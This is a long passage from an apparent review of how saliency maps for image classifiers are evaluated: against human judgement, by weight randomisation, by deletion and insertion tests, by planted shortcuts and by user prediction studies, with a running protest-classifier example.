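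The theorem depends on its proof's assumption that the person is equally accurate on every case, but real people find some cases easier. Suppose the person is 90% accurate on the familiar half of the cases and 50% accurate on the rest, which is still 70% overall, while the AI is 80% accurate on both halves. A person who decides the familiar cases alone and accepts the AI's answer on the others reaches 85%. That beats the AI, even though the person accepts exactly half of its right suggestions and half of its wrong ones. This gain comes from the person knowing their own limits and would be just as large with no map, so it does not support using plausible maps.

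The 87.4% figure also depends on the generous assumption that the person and the AI make errors independently. If the same cases are hard for both, and the person is right on only 40% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, the figure falls to 83.8%, with the person's overall accuracy still at 70%.

Researchers have to measure whether plausibility goes with correctness for each task. In Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray study, at two of three sites, the share of a map's heat that fell on the chest separated correct detections from false alarms no better than chance. People who relied on that share at those two sites would have been close to the situation in the first theorem.

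### Giving people and a network the same regions

If people and a network relied on the same information, a region that lets one of them recognise a picture should also work for the other. Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested this with photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes. They used four kinds of map. Two showed where people looked while classifying and what they outlined as relevant, and the other two came from the explanation methods Grad-CAM and XRAI. Participants tried to classify each photograph with only the most important areas of a map visible, while the researchers recorded reaction times and errors. A second experiment repeated this with a stricter procedure, and in a third, participants rated the maps. The researchers also gave the same visible areas to the network.

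People and the network largely agreed about the segments from the explanation methods. Grad-CAM's segments were easy to interpret for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects, and XRAI's were the opposite. On the segments that came from people's gaze and outlines, human and network performance differed sharply. Regions chosen by people were therefore not equally useful to people and the network, so overlap with such a region doesn't show that the network can use its contents.

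The Grad-CAM result raises another problem for using human agreement as a test. In the earlier eye-tracking study by Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, Grad-CAM overlapped most with people's gaze and outlines for objects, and least for landscapes. Yet people had trouble with Grad-CAM's segments when the images showed objects. The two studies may not be directly comparable, but a likely reason for the difference is that Grad-CAM tended to mark areas such as the lower part of a lighthouse, which overlaps with an outline of the lighthouse but looks much like any other tower. In a desert scene, almost any patch looks like a desert, even if nobody outlined it.

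Hiding most of a photograph produces a picture unlike those the network was trained on. The network may fail on a segment because the surroundings are blanked out, even if it uses that segment in the full photograph. People have a lifetime of practice with partly hidden objects, so some of the difference between their results and the network's may come from the masking.

Müller, Thoß and colleagues also describe three experiments by others that complicate comparisons with people. In one, Zijian Zhang and colleagues asked people to rank 50 segments of a scene by how relevant they were to its label. A new group then saw the segments one at a time, and needed fewer of them to recognise the scene when the order came from an explanation method than when it came from the first group's ranking. This was because the first group had ranked the main object highest and neglected the surroundings.

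Rong and colleagues found the reverse for a network that distinguishes similar bird species. It needed a smaller area of the photograph when the area was chosen from people's eye movements. Liu and colleagues scored eye movements for faithfulness, as if they were saliency maps. The eye movements scored much higher than four explanation methods, although the people knew nothing about the model. This is the best evidence for human agreement, because it shows that a network can depend on the places people look at even when the usual maps don't show it. But Liu and colleagues learned this by testing the model, and other models may behave differently.

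### Changing the map while the predictions stay the same

A saliency map can change completely while the classifier's predictions hardly change. Heo and colleagues (2019) retrained classifiers so that their maps highlighted different regions, with little loss of accuracy. Without changing the classifier, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) altered images too slightly for people to notice and could make the map resemble a pattern of their choice, while the classifier's output stayed almost the same.

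A saliency map can change a lot while the model's predictions stay almost the same, because many explanation methods use derivatives, and a function's slope can change a lot when its value barely does. Suppose someone adds 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a classifier's score, where x is the brightness of one pixel. The score changes by at most 0.001, which will almost never alter a prediction. But its slope changes by up to 10, which can turn a pixel with low saliency into the most salient one on the map.

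Someone could use the same techniques to make the maps highlight the placards and so pass a check against the coders' regions. The agreement score would rise, but the classifier would be no better at recognising protests. Both groups of researchers changed the maps on purpose, so their results don't show how often ordinary training has this effect. The risk is greatest when a company supplies both the classifier and the maps, and the buyer checks only whether the maps look right.

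### The case for keeping human agreement

The most practical defence of checking maps for agreement with human judgement is that people can't use a map they can't read. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) ranks its criteria on this basis, holding that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible and intelligible to be useful. Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility in their list of criteria because it helps people interpret and accept explanations. Müller, Thoß and colleagues want to measure both faithfulness and how well people can interpret maps, and cite evidence that maps that make no sense to people can cause them to distrust an accurate network.

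Unreadable maps are a real problem. *Making Power Explicable in AI* (Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh, 2025) quotes neurosurgeons who had used heat maps while grading brain tumours. One called the maps "totally useless without text". The same surgeon compared the map to asking what makes a car move and being shown a picture of the dashboard with some red on the accelerator and some on various buttons. The surgeon also wondered whether a red area stood for dead tissue, an important sign in grading, but saw that a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere was unmarked.

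These complaints are about what the highlighted regions meant. Even if a map had fitted the tumour's outline perfectly, the surgeon would not have known from it whether the network had responded to dead tissue, the tumour's edge or something else. Jin, Li and Hamarneh illustrate this with three explanations for a picture that a classifier labels as a bee. A vague patch with a plausibility of 0.4 is hard to interpret. A patch with a plausibility of 0.9 is clearer because it falls on the bee's legs. The vague patch also becomes clear if the words "legs, flower" appear next to it, although its plausibility is still 0.4. The words also show that the classifier is using the flower, which is a shortcut.

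This is only an illustration, but it shows that plausibility isn't necessary for understanding. Plausibility can still help, as it does with the second patch. To find out whether people can read its maps, the protest team should ask them what the classifier used and compare their answers. This would measure readability more directly than an overlap score.

The argument from acceptance is weaker. More acceptance is good only if the predictions are reliable enough to justify it, and the team-accuracy table shows how more acceptance can do harm. Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that users should trust each prediction according to its reliability. An explanation that makes mistakes easier to predict can increase trust in the system as a whole, even if it lowers trust in particular predictions.

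A second defence, which is right, is that human agreement becomes informative once researchers have established that a map is faithful. In the protest example, seeing placards with the original method raised the team's confidence in the model only from 50% to 60%. If tests on the model established that the method showed placards for 95% of sound models and only 5% of those that used the watermark, seeing placards would raise it to 95%. The map and the coders' regions would be the same in both cases, so the extra confidence would come entirely from the faithfulness test.

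Even then, the classifier and the coders may use different information from the same place. If the classifier responds to the white rectangles of the placards, for instance, it might fail on a protest with banners. A mismatch is not conclusive either, because the coders may have overlooked something useful, as people did in Zijian Zhang and colleagues' experiment when they neglected the surroundings.

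Jin, Li and Hamarneh keep human agreement as an intermediate measure. They would first test a method for faithfulness, then check whether its maps are more plausible when the classifier is right than when it is wrong. A team therefore can't pass the test by making every map look better. They distinguish improving the maps' appearance from training the classifier itself to use the features people consider relevant, which can legitimately make its maps more plausible.

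Most of the objections do not rule out this use of agreement, but it still has limits. The relationship between plausibility and correctness can change from one dataset to the next. Chapagai and colleagues' error detector learned a slight pattern from American X-rays that made it perform worse in Hanoi, so a hospital would have to repeat the check on its own patients. The check can also miss a shortcut, because the watermark usually predicts the right label on photographs from the same collection. To find the shortcut, the team has to vary the watermark and the placards separately and see how the classifier's output changes.

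## Testing a map against the model itself

Researchers test whether a saliency map is faithful by changing the model, the photograph or the training data and watching how the map or the classifier's output responds. They can also check whether people who have studied the maps can predict what the classifier will do. The protest team should run these tests alongside its comparison with the coders, because each method has faults that another can expose.

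### Randomising the weights

A classifier's weights hold everything it learned in training, so a map that explains the trained classifier should change when random numbers replace those weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed a map for a trained network, randomised the layer nearest the output and computed the map again. They continued down the network layer by layer until no trained weights were left, measuring at each stage how similar the new map was to the original. In a related test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

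Plain derivatives and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the derivative back through each ReLU, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, did too.

Integrated gradients was harder to judge because the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately if the researchers kept the plus and minus signs of the scores. The method multiplies each derivative by the pixel's difference from a blank image, usually a black one. A black pixel therefore scores zero whatever the weights are, and a white digit on a black background keeps its shape even if the derivatives are noise.

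Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector and found that those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants matched it most closely. Even an untrained network can produce a map that shows edges. In a network with one layer of filters, the derivative at a pixel depends on which filter positions around it are active. Across a plain wall, the pattern of active positions is the same everywhere, so the derivative is constant until the pattern changes at an edge, such as the border of a placard.

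If the protest team randomises the classifier's weights and the map still marks the placards, the team should discard the map, because the method would have marked them for an untrained classifier too. If the map changes, it depends on the weights but may still be wrong. For example, Grad-CAM's averaging error made placards look important to a network that used only the watermark's corner. That error also depends on the weights, so a map that contains it can change when they are randomised.

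Researchers still use the test, with various similarity scores. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its maps before and after randomisation scored as more similar on ordinary correlation than on rank correlation. In Adebayo and colleagues' ImageNet results, Grad-CAM's structural similarity score stayed as high as those of the two methods that failed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, explain what is wrong with structural similarity here. It compares two maps, $A$ and $B$, patch by patch, and one of its factors is

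$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score. The test would then rate the noise as highly sensitive to the model. Derivatives in ReLU networks look rather like noise, which helps them pass.

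Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes change little when a model's layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no classifier above them can use it, so the lake should be blank in the map both before and after the upper layers are randomised. In ResNet-34, which has shortcuts that carry information past each group of layers, randomising a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 labels clearly correlated with the originals.

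They cite earlier critics who had found that integrated gradients passes if the signs are kept, and that the same method can pass on one task and fail on another. These findings are compatible with the idea that a map should depend on the weights, but they mean that the team shouldn't rank methods by how much their maps change.

### Deleting and restoring regions

A deletion test removes parts of the image, starting with the most salient on the map, and records the model's probability for the label after each step. The area under the curve is the average probability during the removal, so a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most salient parts first, so a larger area is better.

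Suppose software removes a photograph a quarter at a time in the map's order, and the classifier's probability of "protest" falls from 0.93 to 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.05. The area under straight lines joining those points is 0.24. Removal in random order lowers the probability to 0.80, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05, which gives an area of 0.52. The smaller area for the map's order shows that the map has found regions that matter more to the classifier than random ones.

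Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, ran both tests on 200 photographs of hand signs.

| Order of removal or restoration | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

When deletion followed Grad-CAM's order, the probability averaged 8.1%, compared with 21.1% for random order. Grad-CAM's score was 62% of the way from the random score to the best possible one on deletion, and 72% on insertion. Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network relies on the highlighted region, which was usually the signing hand. That conclusion is reasonable, but random order is easy to beat. A blob at the centre of the photograph might also cover most hands, and they didn't test one.

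Random deletion gives an area of 0.211 and random insertion gives 0.605. These areas should be about equal if both tests use the same fill-in for missing pixels, because random deletion and insertion then pass through the same kinds of partly filled-in image in opposite directions. The tests probably used different fill-ins, although the paper mentions only a blurred one. Each area can still be compared with the random score in its own column.

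The Grad-CAM++ maps were tidier than the Grad-CAM maps but less faithful to the network. They marked the fingers tightly, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Ahmed and Syfullah multiplied each photograph by its map, which darkens the areas the map marks as unimportant. The network's confidence fell by 97% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 54% with Grad-CAM, because the network was using more of the hand than the Grad-CAM++ maps showed.

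### Fill-in, patch size and target label

In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues showed how much a deletion test depends on what replaces the missing patches. They filled patches of breast MRI scans with black, white, or the darkest value in the scan. They also used attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch. The table gives deletion areas for three of their methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all layers with derivatives.

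| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

All three methods easily beat random order with attention masking, but none clearly beat it with black patches, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The black and white values lay outside the range of any test scan, so the patches themselves probably disrupted the network. An area of 0.355 is close to the one third expected from guessing among the three diagnoses, which suggests that black patches ruined the prediction wherever they were placed.

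The choice of target label can also change which map scores better. Grad-CAM normally explains one label, whereas a map of the last layer's attention weights is the same for every label. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, using the absolute value of each derivative. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, so it went from beating last-layer attention, which scored 0.407, to losing to it.

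They list patch size among the choices that can affect the result, but they didn't vary it. Removing tiny patches can leave an object recognisable from the parts of the image between them, while removing large ones also takes out neighbouring regions that the map ranked low. The protest team should try at least two patch sizes and two fill-ins, and trust a method only if it beats random order in every combination.

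Another remedy, by Hooker and colleagues, is to retrain the network on images with the highest-scoring pixels removed, so that its training includes such gaps. Several methods then did little better than random. But this tests a different network from the one the maps explain.

### Planting a shortcut

A team can also give a classifier a known flaw and see whether the map reveals it. The protest team would first remove the news agency's watermark from all its photographs. It would then add a new watermark to every protest photograph and no others, and train several copies of the classifier on these photographs. For comparison, it would train more copies on photographs where the watermark appears at random and predicts nothing.

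Before looking at any maps, the team has to confirm that the first group of copies learned to rely on the watermark. They did if adding it to a picture of a beach raises the probability they assign to "protest" from 0.02 to 0.90. Without this check, a map that doesn't highlight the watermark could be correct, because the copies might not be using it.

The team then counts how often the map marks the watermark in each group of copies. These counts provide measurements of the error rates that were assumed in the earlier examples.

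A saliency map that reveals a model's use of a watermark may still miss other shortcuts. A watermark is small, sharp and always in the same corner, and the team knows where to look. A grey sky covers a large area with no clear boundary, and a map that highlights the sky doesn't show that its greyness mattered.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether saliency maps help people learn how a classifier behaves. Participants saw five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, a saliency map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images, shown without maps so that a map couldn't reveal the answer. They did this three times. One group never saw maps, and another saw maps of visually striking areas, which software computed without using the classifier.

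The study recruited 1,150 people for three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, because the researchers had trained it on biased photographs. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that look alike to non-experts. In the third, it confused kit foxes with red foxes. In half of the husky and fox examples, the network's answer was wrong, so people couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal. Each score below is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps.

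| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking areas, no classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain derivative | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM did most to reveal the planted shortcut, raising average accuracy from 62% to 82%. On the leaves, the plain derivative and SmoothGrad did slightly better than Grad-CAM, and on the foxes no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows which part of an image affected a network but not what the network responded to there, which matches the neurosurgeons' complaints. Ahmed and Syfullah found the same limit in five photographs that their network misclassified, where the maps for the right and wrong signs both covered the same hand.

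Methods with better deletion scores didn't produce more useful maps. If anything, their maps were slightly less useful, though with only six methods and three tasks the evidence is weak. A useful map has to be readable as well as faithful, and the deletion test measures only faithfulness. So a map that fails to help people may still be faithful. The prediction test is affordable at about $50 per method and task, but its result applies to the people and images the team chose.

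### When user understanding and mathematical scores disagree

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME on both kinds of test. Their 166 participants, mostly graduates in information technology, each saw maps from one method. For each of 12 ImageNet labels, they looked at three photographs with maps and estimated how often the classifier was right about that label. They also predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

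| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of heat inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People did best with Grad-CAM, although its lead over Guided Backpropagation on single photographs wasn't statistically significant. Guided Backpropagation came first on four of the seven mathematical scores, including deletion, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that it barely depends on the model's weights. Binder and colleagues had seen the same conflict. When they covered parts of the image, Guided Backpropagation beat plain derivatives and integrated gradients. Perhaps it marks the outlines and textures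 of the main object, which most trained classifiers need, without showing what this particular classifier learned. A method can do well on deletion and still fail randomisation, so a team needs both tests.

Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the three groups, so asking people which maps they trusted wouldn't have identified the most useful method.

Kares and colleagues also looked for mathematical scores that predict understanding. For Guided Backpropagation and LIME, people judged accuracy better on labels whose maps had better deletion scores. For LIME, better insertion scores went with worse judgements. These patterns are weak evidence. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between labels, so it treated many people's answers about the same 12 labels as separate evidence. It also made 21 such comparisons.

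### Vision-language models

A model that answers questions about images can produce a saliency map through its answers. *AnswerMap* (preprint, September 2026) cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the target is in it. Multiplying the probability of "yes" for a row by the probability for a column gives the saliency of the cell where they cross, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The map takes 16 questions, whereas covering the cells one at a time takes 65 runs. The method needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it also works with closed models that provide them.

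In the paper's first test, the model points at the object and the researchers check whether the map is hot there. On one set of descriptions, the map was hotter at the model's chosen point than at a random cell in 82% of cases. The figure was 65% for maps made by covering cells one at a time and 38% for maps of the model's attention weights, even at their best layer. It fell to exactly 50% when the researchers made the map from a blank image, and to 48% when they made it from another photograph.

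The second test covers the hottest eight of the map's 64 cells with grey and asks the model the original question again. For questions about text in photographs, this changed 53% of the answers that had been right. Covering cells chosen from the attention weights changed 19%, and covering random cells changed 8%. For questions about objects and their relations, the figures were 22%, 3% and 4.5%, in the same order.

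The deletion result is the stronger of the two. Pointing and answering questions about strips are both ways of asking the model where something is, so they can agree even if the model used other evidence for its original answer. Deletion is also limited, because covering the words on a shop sign stops a model from reading them, so a map from ordinary text-detection software might do just as well. Comparing *AnswerMap* with such a map, or with one from a different model, would show how much it reveals about the model being tested.

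The method can also highlight empty areas. If a photograph shows two placards at opposite corners, the map highlights the two empty corners as well, because their rows and columns each contain a placard.

### Classifying protests from named objects

Political scientists can avoid much of this difficulty by building a classifier that works with objects instead of pixels. Scholz, Weidmann and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Computer Vision Interpretability*, did this with 141,538 social media images from ten countries. Software first outlines the objects in each image, assigns each object to one of 1,203 categories, and adds up the area each category covers. A set of decision trees then uses only these areas to predict whether the image shows a protest.

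Scholz and colleagues tested which objects matter by shuffling one column of the list at a time. Shuffling the flag column, for example, gives each image the flag area of another image, so flag area no longer helps predict the label. The loss of accuracy shows how much the classifier relied on flags. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted protests that are real with the share of real protests that the classifier finds. Shuffling people lowered the score by 0.19, flags by 0.03, signboards by 0.02 and banners by 0.01.

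This improves on reading heat maps because it identifies specific objects, whereas a red patch over a crowd could mean people, their clothes or the flags they carry. It also covers the whole collection, so nobody has to generalise from a few pictures. The results can be compared between countries. Cars mattered more than usual in Argentina, where people protested from their vehicles during the pandemic, and candles mattered more in Lebanon, where people held vigils. Another advantage for the protest team is that the decision trees can't learn a watermark, which isn't among the categories, unless the software mistakes it for something else, such as a signboard.

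Scholz and colleagues also compared four heat maps of one protest photograph. Grad-CAM marked a group of people, while an attention map marked a flag and some foliage. They present this difference as a weakness of heat maps, but they note in a footnote to their preprint that the attention map came from a different network, so the two networks may have used different parts of the image.

The decision trees are less accurate than the neural networks. Their best version reached an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.75 for a ResNet50 trained on the same images and 0.82 for a vision transformer. The categories don't include fire or police officers, both common at protests. Shuffling can also understate the importance of objects that appear together. For example, shirts hardly mattered because the area covered by people already provided the same information. The results explain the decision trees,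 not the more accurate transformer.

As a check against human judgement, one coder named up to three objects that made each of 1,000 images recognisable as a protest. People and flags came first, as they did for the classifier. The software had given 68% of the coder's objects the same name, or 74% when related words counted. Only the shuffling shows what the classifier used, because these percentages measure how often the software recognised what the coder saw.

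### The protest classifier on the test bench

The protest team's most direct test is to digitally paint over the placards, the watermark or both in each photograph, then run the classifier on the original and the three edited versions. As with the coders, the team should also paint over an equally large patch of pavement as a control. The invented probabilities of "protest" below show three patterns to look for.

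| Version of the photograph | Model uses placards | Model uses watermark | Model accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Placards removed | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Watermark removed | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Both removed | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

This works because the team already suspects the watermark. The other tests help with shortcuts that nobody has thought of, and show how much the team can rely on its maps.

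| Test | Result | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The map still marks the placards | The method is tracing lettering or edges, so the match with the coders says nothing about the classifier |
| Random weights | The map changes | The map depends on training, but may mark the wrong thing |
| Deletion | No faster than random order | The map misses what the classifier uses, or the fill-in disrupts it everywhere |
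| Deletion | Faster than random order and a central blob | The marked regions affect the output, though others may too |
| Planted watermark | The map marks placards anyway | The method hides this kind of shortcut, so a map of placards can't clear the real classifier |
| Planted watermark | The map marks the watermark | A real map without the watermark is evidence that the classifier doesn't use it |
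| Prediction | People do better with maps | The maps tell these people something true about the classifier |
| Prediction | People do no better | The maps may be unfaithful, or faithful but hard to read |

Deletion can mislead the team if either the placards or the watermark is enough for the classifier. Suppose the map marks only the placards. Removing them lowers the probability only from 0.93 to 0.90, so the map looks wrong. But once the watermark is removed, the probability is 0.89 with the placards and 0.08 without them. The map correctly marks one of the two features and misses the other, which the team can find out only by also testing a version with both removed.

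## What agreement scores can be used for

Once tests on the model have shown that an explanation method is reasonably faithful, researchers can keep that method fixed and compare classifiers by their agreement with human judgement. A low score may then mean that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Researchers also train networks to match human references, which can improve a classifier but makes its agreement score useless as evidence.

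### Screening for shortcuts

Bang and colleagues average the agreement score over a whole dataset and report it next to accuracy, so nobody has to look through the maps one by one. In one test, they added a coloured square to the corner of every picture in a set of handwritten digits. They trained one network on pictures where the colour indicated the digit, and another on pictures where the colour was random. On pictures where the colour matched the digit, the two networks were 99.6% and 98.1% accurate, but the hottest point of the map fell on the digit in only 4.8% of pictures for the first network and 69.9% for the second. With random colours, the first network's accuracy dropped to 46.1%, which confirmed that it relied on the square.

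They also trained networks to recognise smiles. In one network's training photographs, black-haired people were usually smiling and blond people usually weren't. On test photographs with a similar bias, this network was 93.6% accurate, compared with 91.8% for a network trained on balanced photographs. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the mouth in 26.3% of photographs for the balanced network and in none for the biased one. The biased network's accuracy fell to 66.2% on balanced test photographs.

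The score separated the networks in both tests, but it's hard to say how low a score has to be to indicate a shortcut. Even the balanced network's maps missed the mouth in nearly three quarters of the photographs. Bang and colleagues then trained three more networks on balanced data.

| Network | Accuracy | Hottest point on the mouth | Hottest point on the nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% |
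| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% |

Network B would score almost as badly as the biased network when checked against the mouth, although hair colour couldn't have helped it in training. Bang and colleagues point out that people can also recognise a smile from the cheeks and eyes. A low score may mean that the human reference is too narrow. For example, if the protest team's coders circled only placards, a classifier that recognised protests by raised fists would look faulty.

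The largest test covered 195 ImageNet classifiers and used boxes around the objects as the human reference. IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 for maps of the plain derivative and from 0.1 to 0.6 for Grad-CAM, which the researchers could apply to 150 of the networks, so an IoU of 0.2 is near the top of the range for derivative maps and near the bottom for Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but their derivative maps were blocky, so the scores of the two designs aren't directly comparable. The choice between IoU and the pointing game mattered less, because the two ranked the networks similarly (a rank correlation of 0.902).

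Some accurate networks had low agreement, and some networks with high agreement were inaccurate. Bang and colleagues suggest that a network can use a shortcut inside the object, such as recognising apples only by their red colour. Agreement also didn't predict how well a network could learn new labels from one example of each.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

Bang and colleagues report that this kind of screening works even when the shortcut isn't known in advance. In their tests, however, the shortcut was present in the images they scored and lay outside the human reference. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested harder cases. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the training images for one label. They counted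 a network as relying on the planted feature only if adding it to images the network had given other labels switched more than 85% of them to the label paired with that feature in training.

They then measured the structural similarity between maps, which is 1 when the maps are identical. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Plain derivative | Guided Backpropagation |
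|---|---|---|
| Tag in the image, network uses it: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Tag in the image, network ignores it: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| No tag in the image: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps can reveal the tag if it's in the image. But the values in the second row are nearly as high, so the maps also tend to mark the tag when the network ignores it. A person who sees a highlighted tag could easily conclude that a sound network relies on it.

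The third row covers someone who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. With Guided Backpropagation, the two networks' maps look much alike. The derivative maps differ more, but that wouldn't help an engineer who has only one network. Binder and colleagues showed that noise can also cause low structural similarity. None of the four explanation methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

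Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned about possible shortcuts. People who saw the maps seem to have doubted the classifier more without rejecting it. The only group with a median of 2 had received the warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user names.

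*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. The protest team's safest approach is to screen a random sample of its whole collection. The watermark is on most of the protest photographs, so it will appear in the sample even if nobody suspects it. A hand-picked set of clean photographs could leave it out.

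### What a mismatch is worth

A mismatch between a map and the coders' regions is often stronger evidence than a match. In the earlier example, a map that highlighted the placards raised the team's confidence in its classifier from 50% to only 60%. A map that did not highlight them would appear for 10% of sound classifiers and 40% of those that used the watermark. Such a map would multiply the odds of a shortcut by four, so it should raise the team's confidence that there is one from 50% to 80%.

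A mismatch between a saliency map and human judgement suggests a flawed classifier only if good classifiers rarely produce such mismatches. In the smile test, most of the balanced network's maps missed the mouth, so a single miss was very weak evidence of a flaw. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found weaken the evidence from a mismatch in the same way.

A mismatch is also more useful because it gives the team something to test. If the map marks the lower corner, the team can paint over that corner and rerun the classifier. The team should take the photographs with the lowest agreement scores, group them by what the maps mark, and test each group by editing its photographs. It should also test a random sample of the matches, because the explanation method may fail to reveal a shortcut.

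### Training a network to match people

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network gives wrong labels. To train a network on human attention, researchers add a second term that is high when the network's map differs from the human reference. Linsley and colleagues, who collected the ClickMe maps, used this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\sum_l \left\lVert \frac{G_l}{\lVert G_l\rVert} - \frac{M_l}{\lVert M_l\rVert}\right\rVert$$

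$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary loss, and $G_l$ is the players' map, resized to the grid of layer $l$. $M_l$ summarises the attention mask that the network uses to weight positions at that layer. Dividing each map by its length, $\lVert\cdot\rVert$, removes differences in overall brightness. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the match counts relative to the labels.

Suppose a photograph has two cells, a placard and a watermark. The human reference is (1, 0) and the mask is (3, 4). Dividing the mask by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.89 away from the reference. If training changes the mask to (4, 3), the distance falls to 0.63.

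Linsley and colleagues found that this training reduced the share of wrong labels from 53.9% to 49.3% and raised the network's match with the players' maps from 64% to 89% of the human ceiling. Training on boxes around the objects worked less well, so the detail in the players' maps evidently helped.

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* extends the idea to networks without an attention mask. Its extra term compares the human reference $G$ with $M$, a map of the derivative of the network's output:

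$$\lambda_1\sum_i \left\lVert z(P_i(M))^+ - z(P_i(G))^+\right\rVert$$

$P_i$ blurs and shrinks a map to level $i$ of a series of increasingly coarse versions, so the maps must agree in broad outline as well as in detail. The function $z$ standardises the values, and the plus sign sets those below average to zero. With this term, a vision transformer's agreement with the ClickMe maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling, and its accuracy improved by 4%.

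### More accurate networks, less agreement

The harmonisation researchers first compared 84 existing networks with the ClickMe maps. The best match, DenseNet121, reached only 38% of the human ceiling, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, reached 22% of the ceiling, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Only half of the networks matched the players' maps better than the average ClickMe map did, and that average depends on people's habits, not on the particular image.

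A follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), covered hundreds of networks. Agreement rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell. It peaked with an adversarially trained network, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. More accurate networks relied more on features such as background textures. In one example, a transformer used watermarks.

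Some of the decline may come from the maps rather than from the image features the networks use. Both studies used derivative maps, which Bang and colleagues found to be blocky for transformers, and many recent networks are transformers. Bhusal and colleagues found that people trust derivative maps more when the network is adversarially trained, though the maps are hardly more faithful. This might help explain why the highest-scoring network was adversarially trained.

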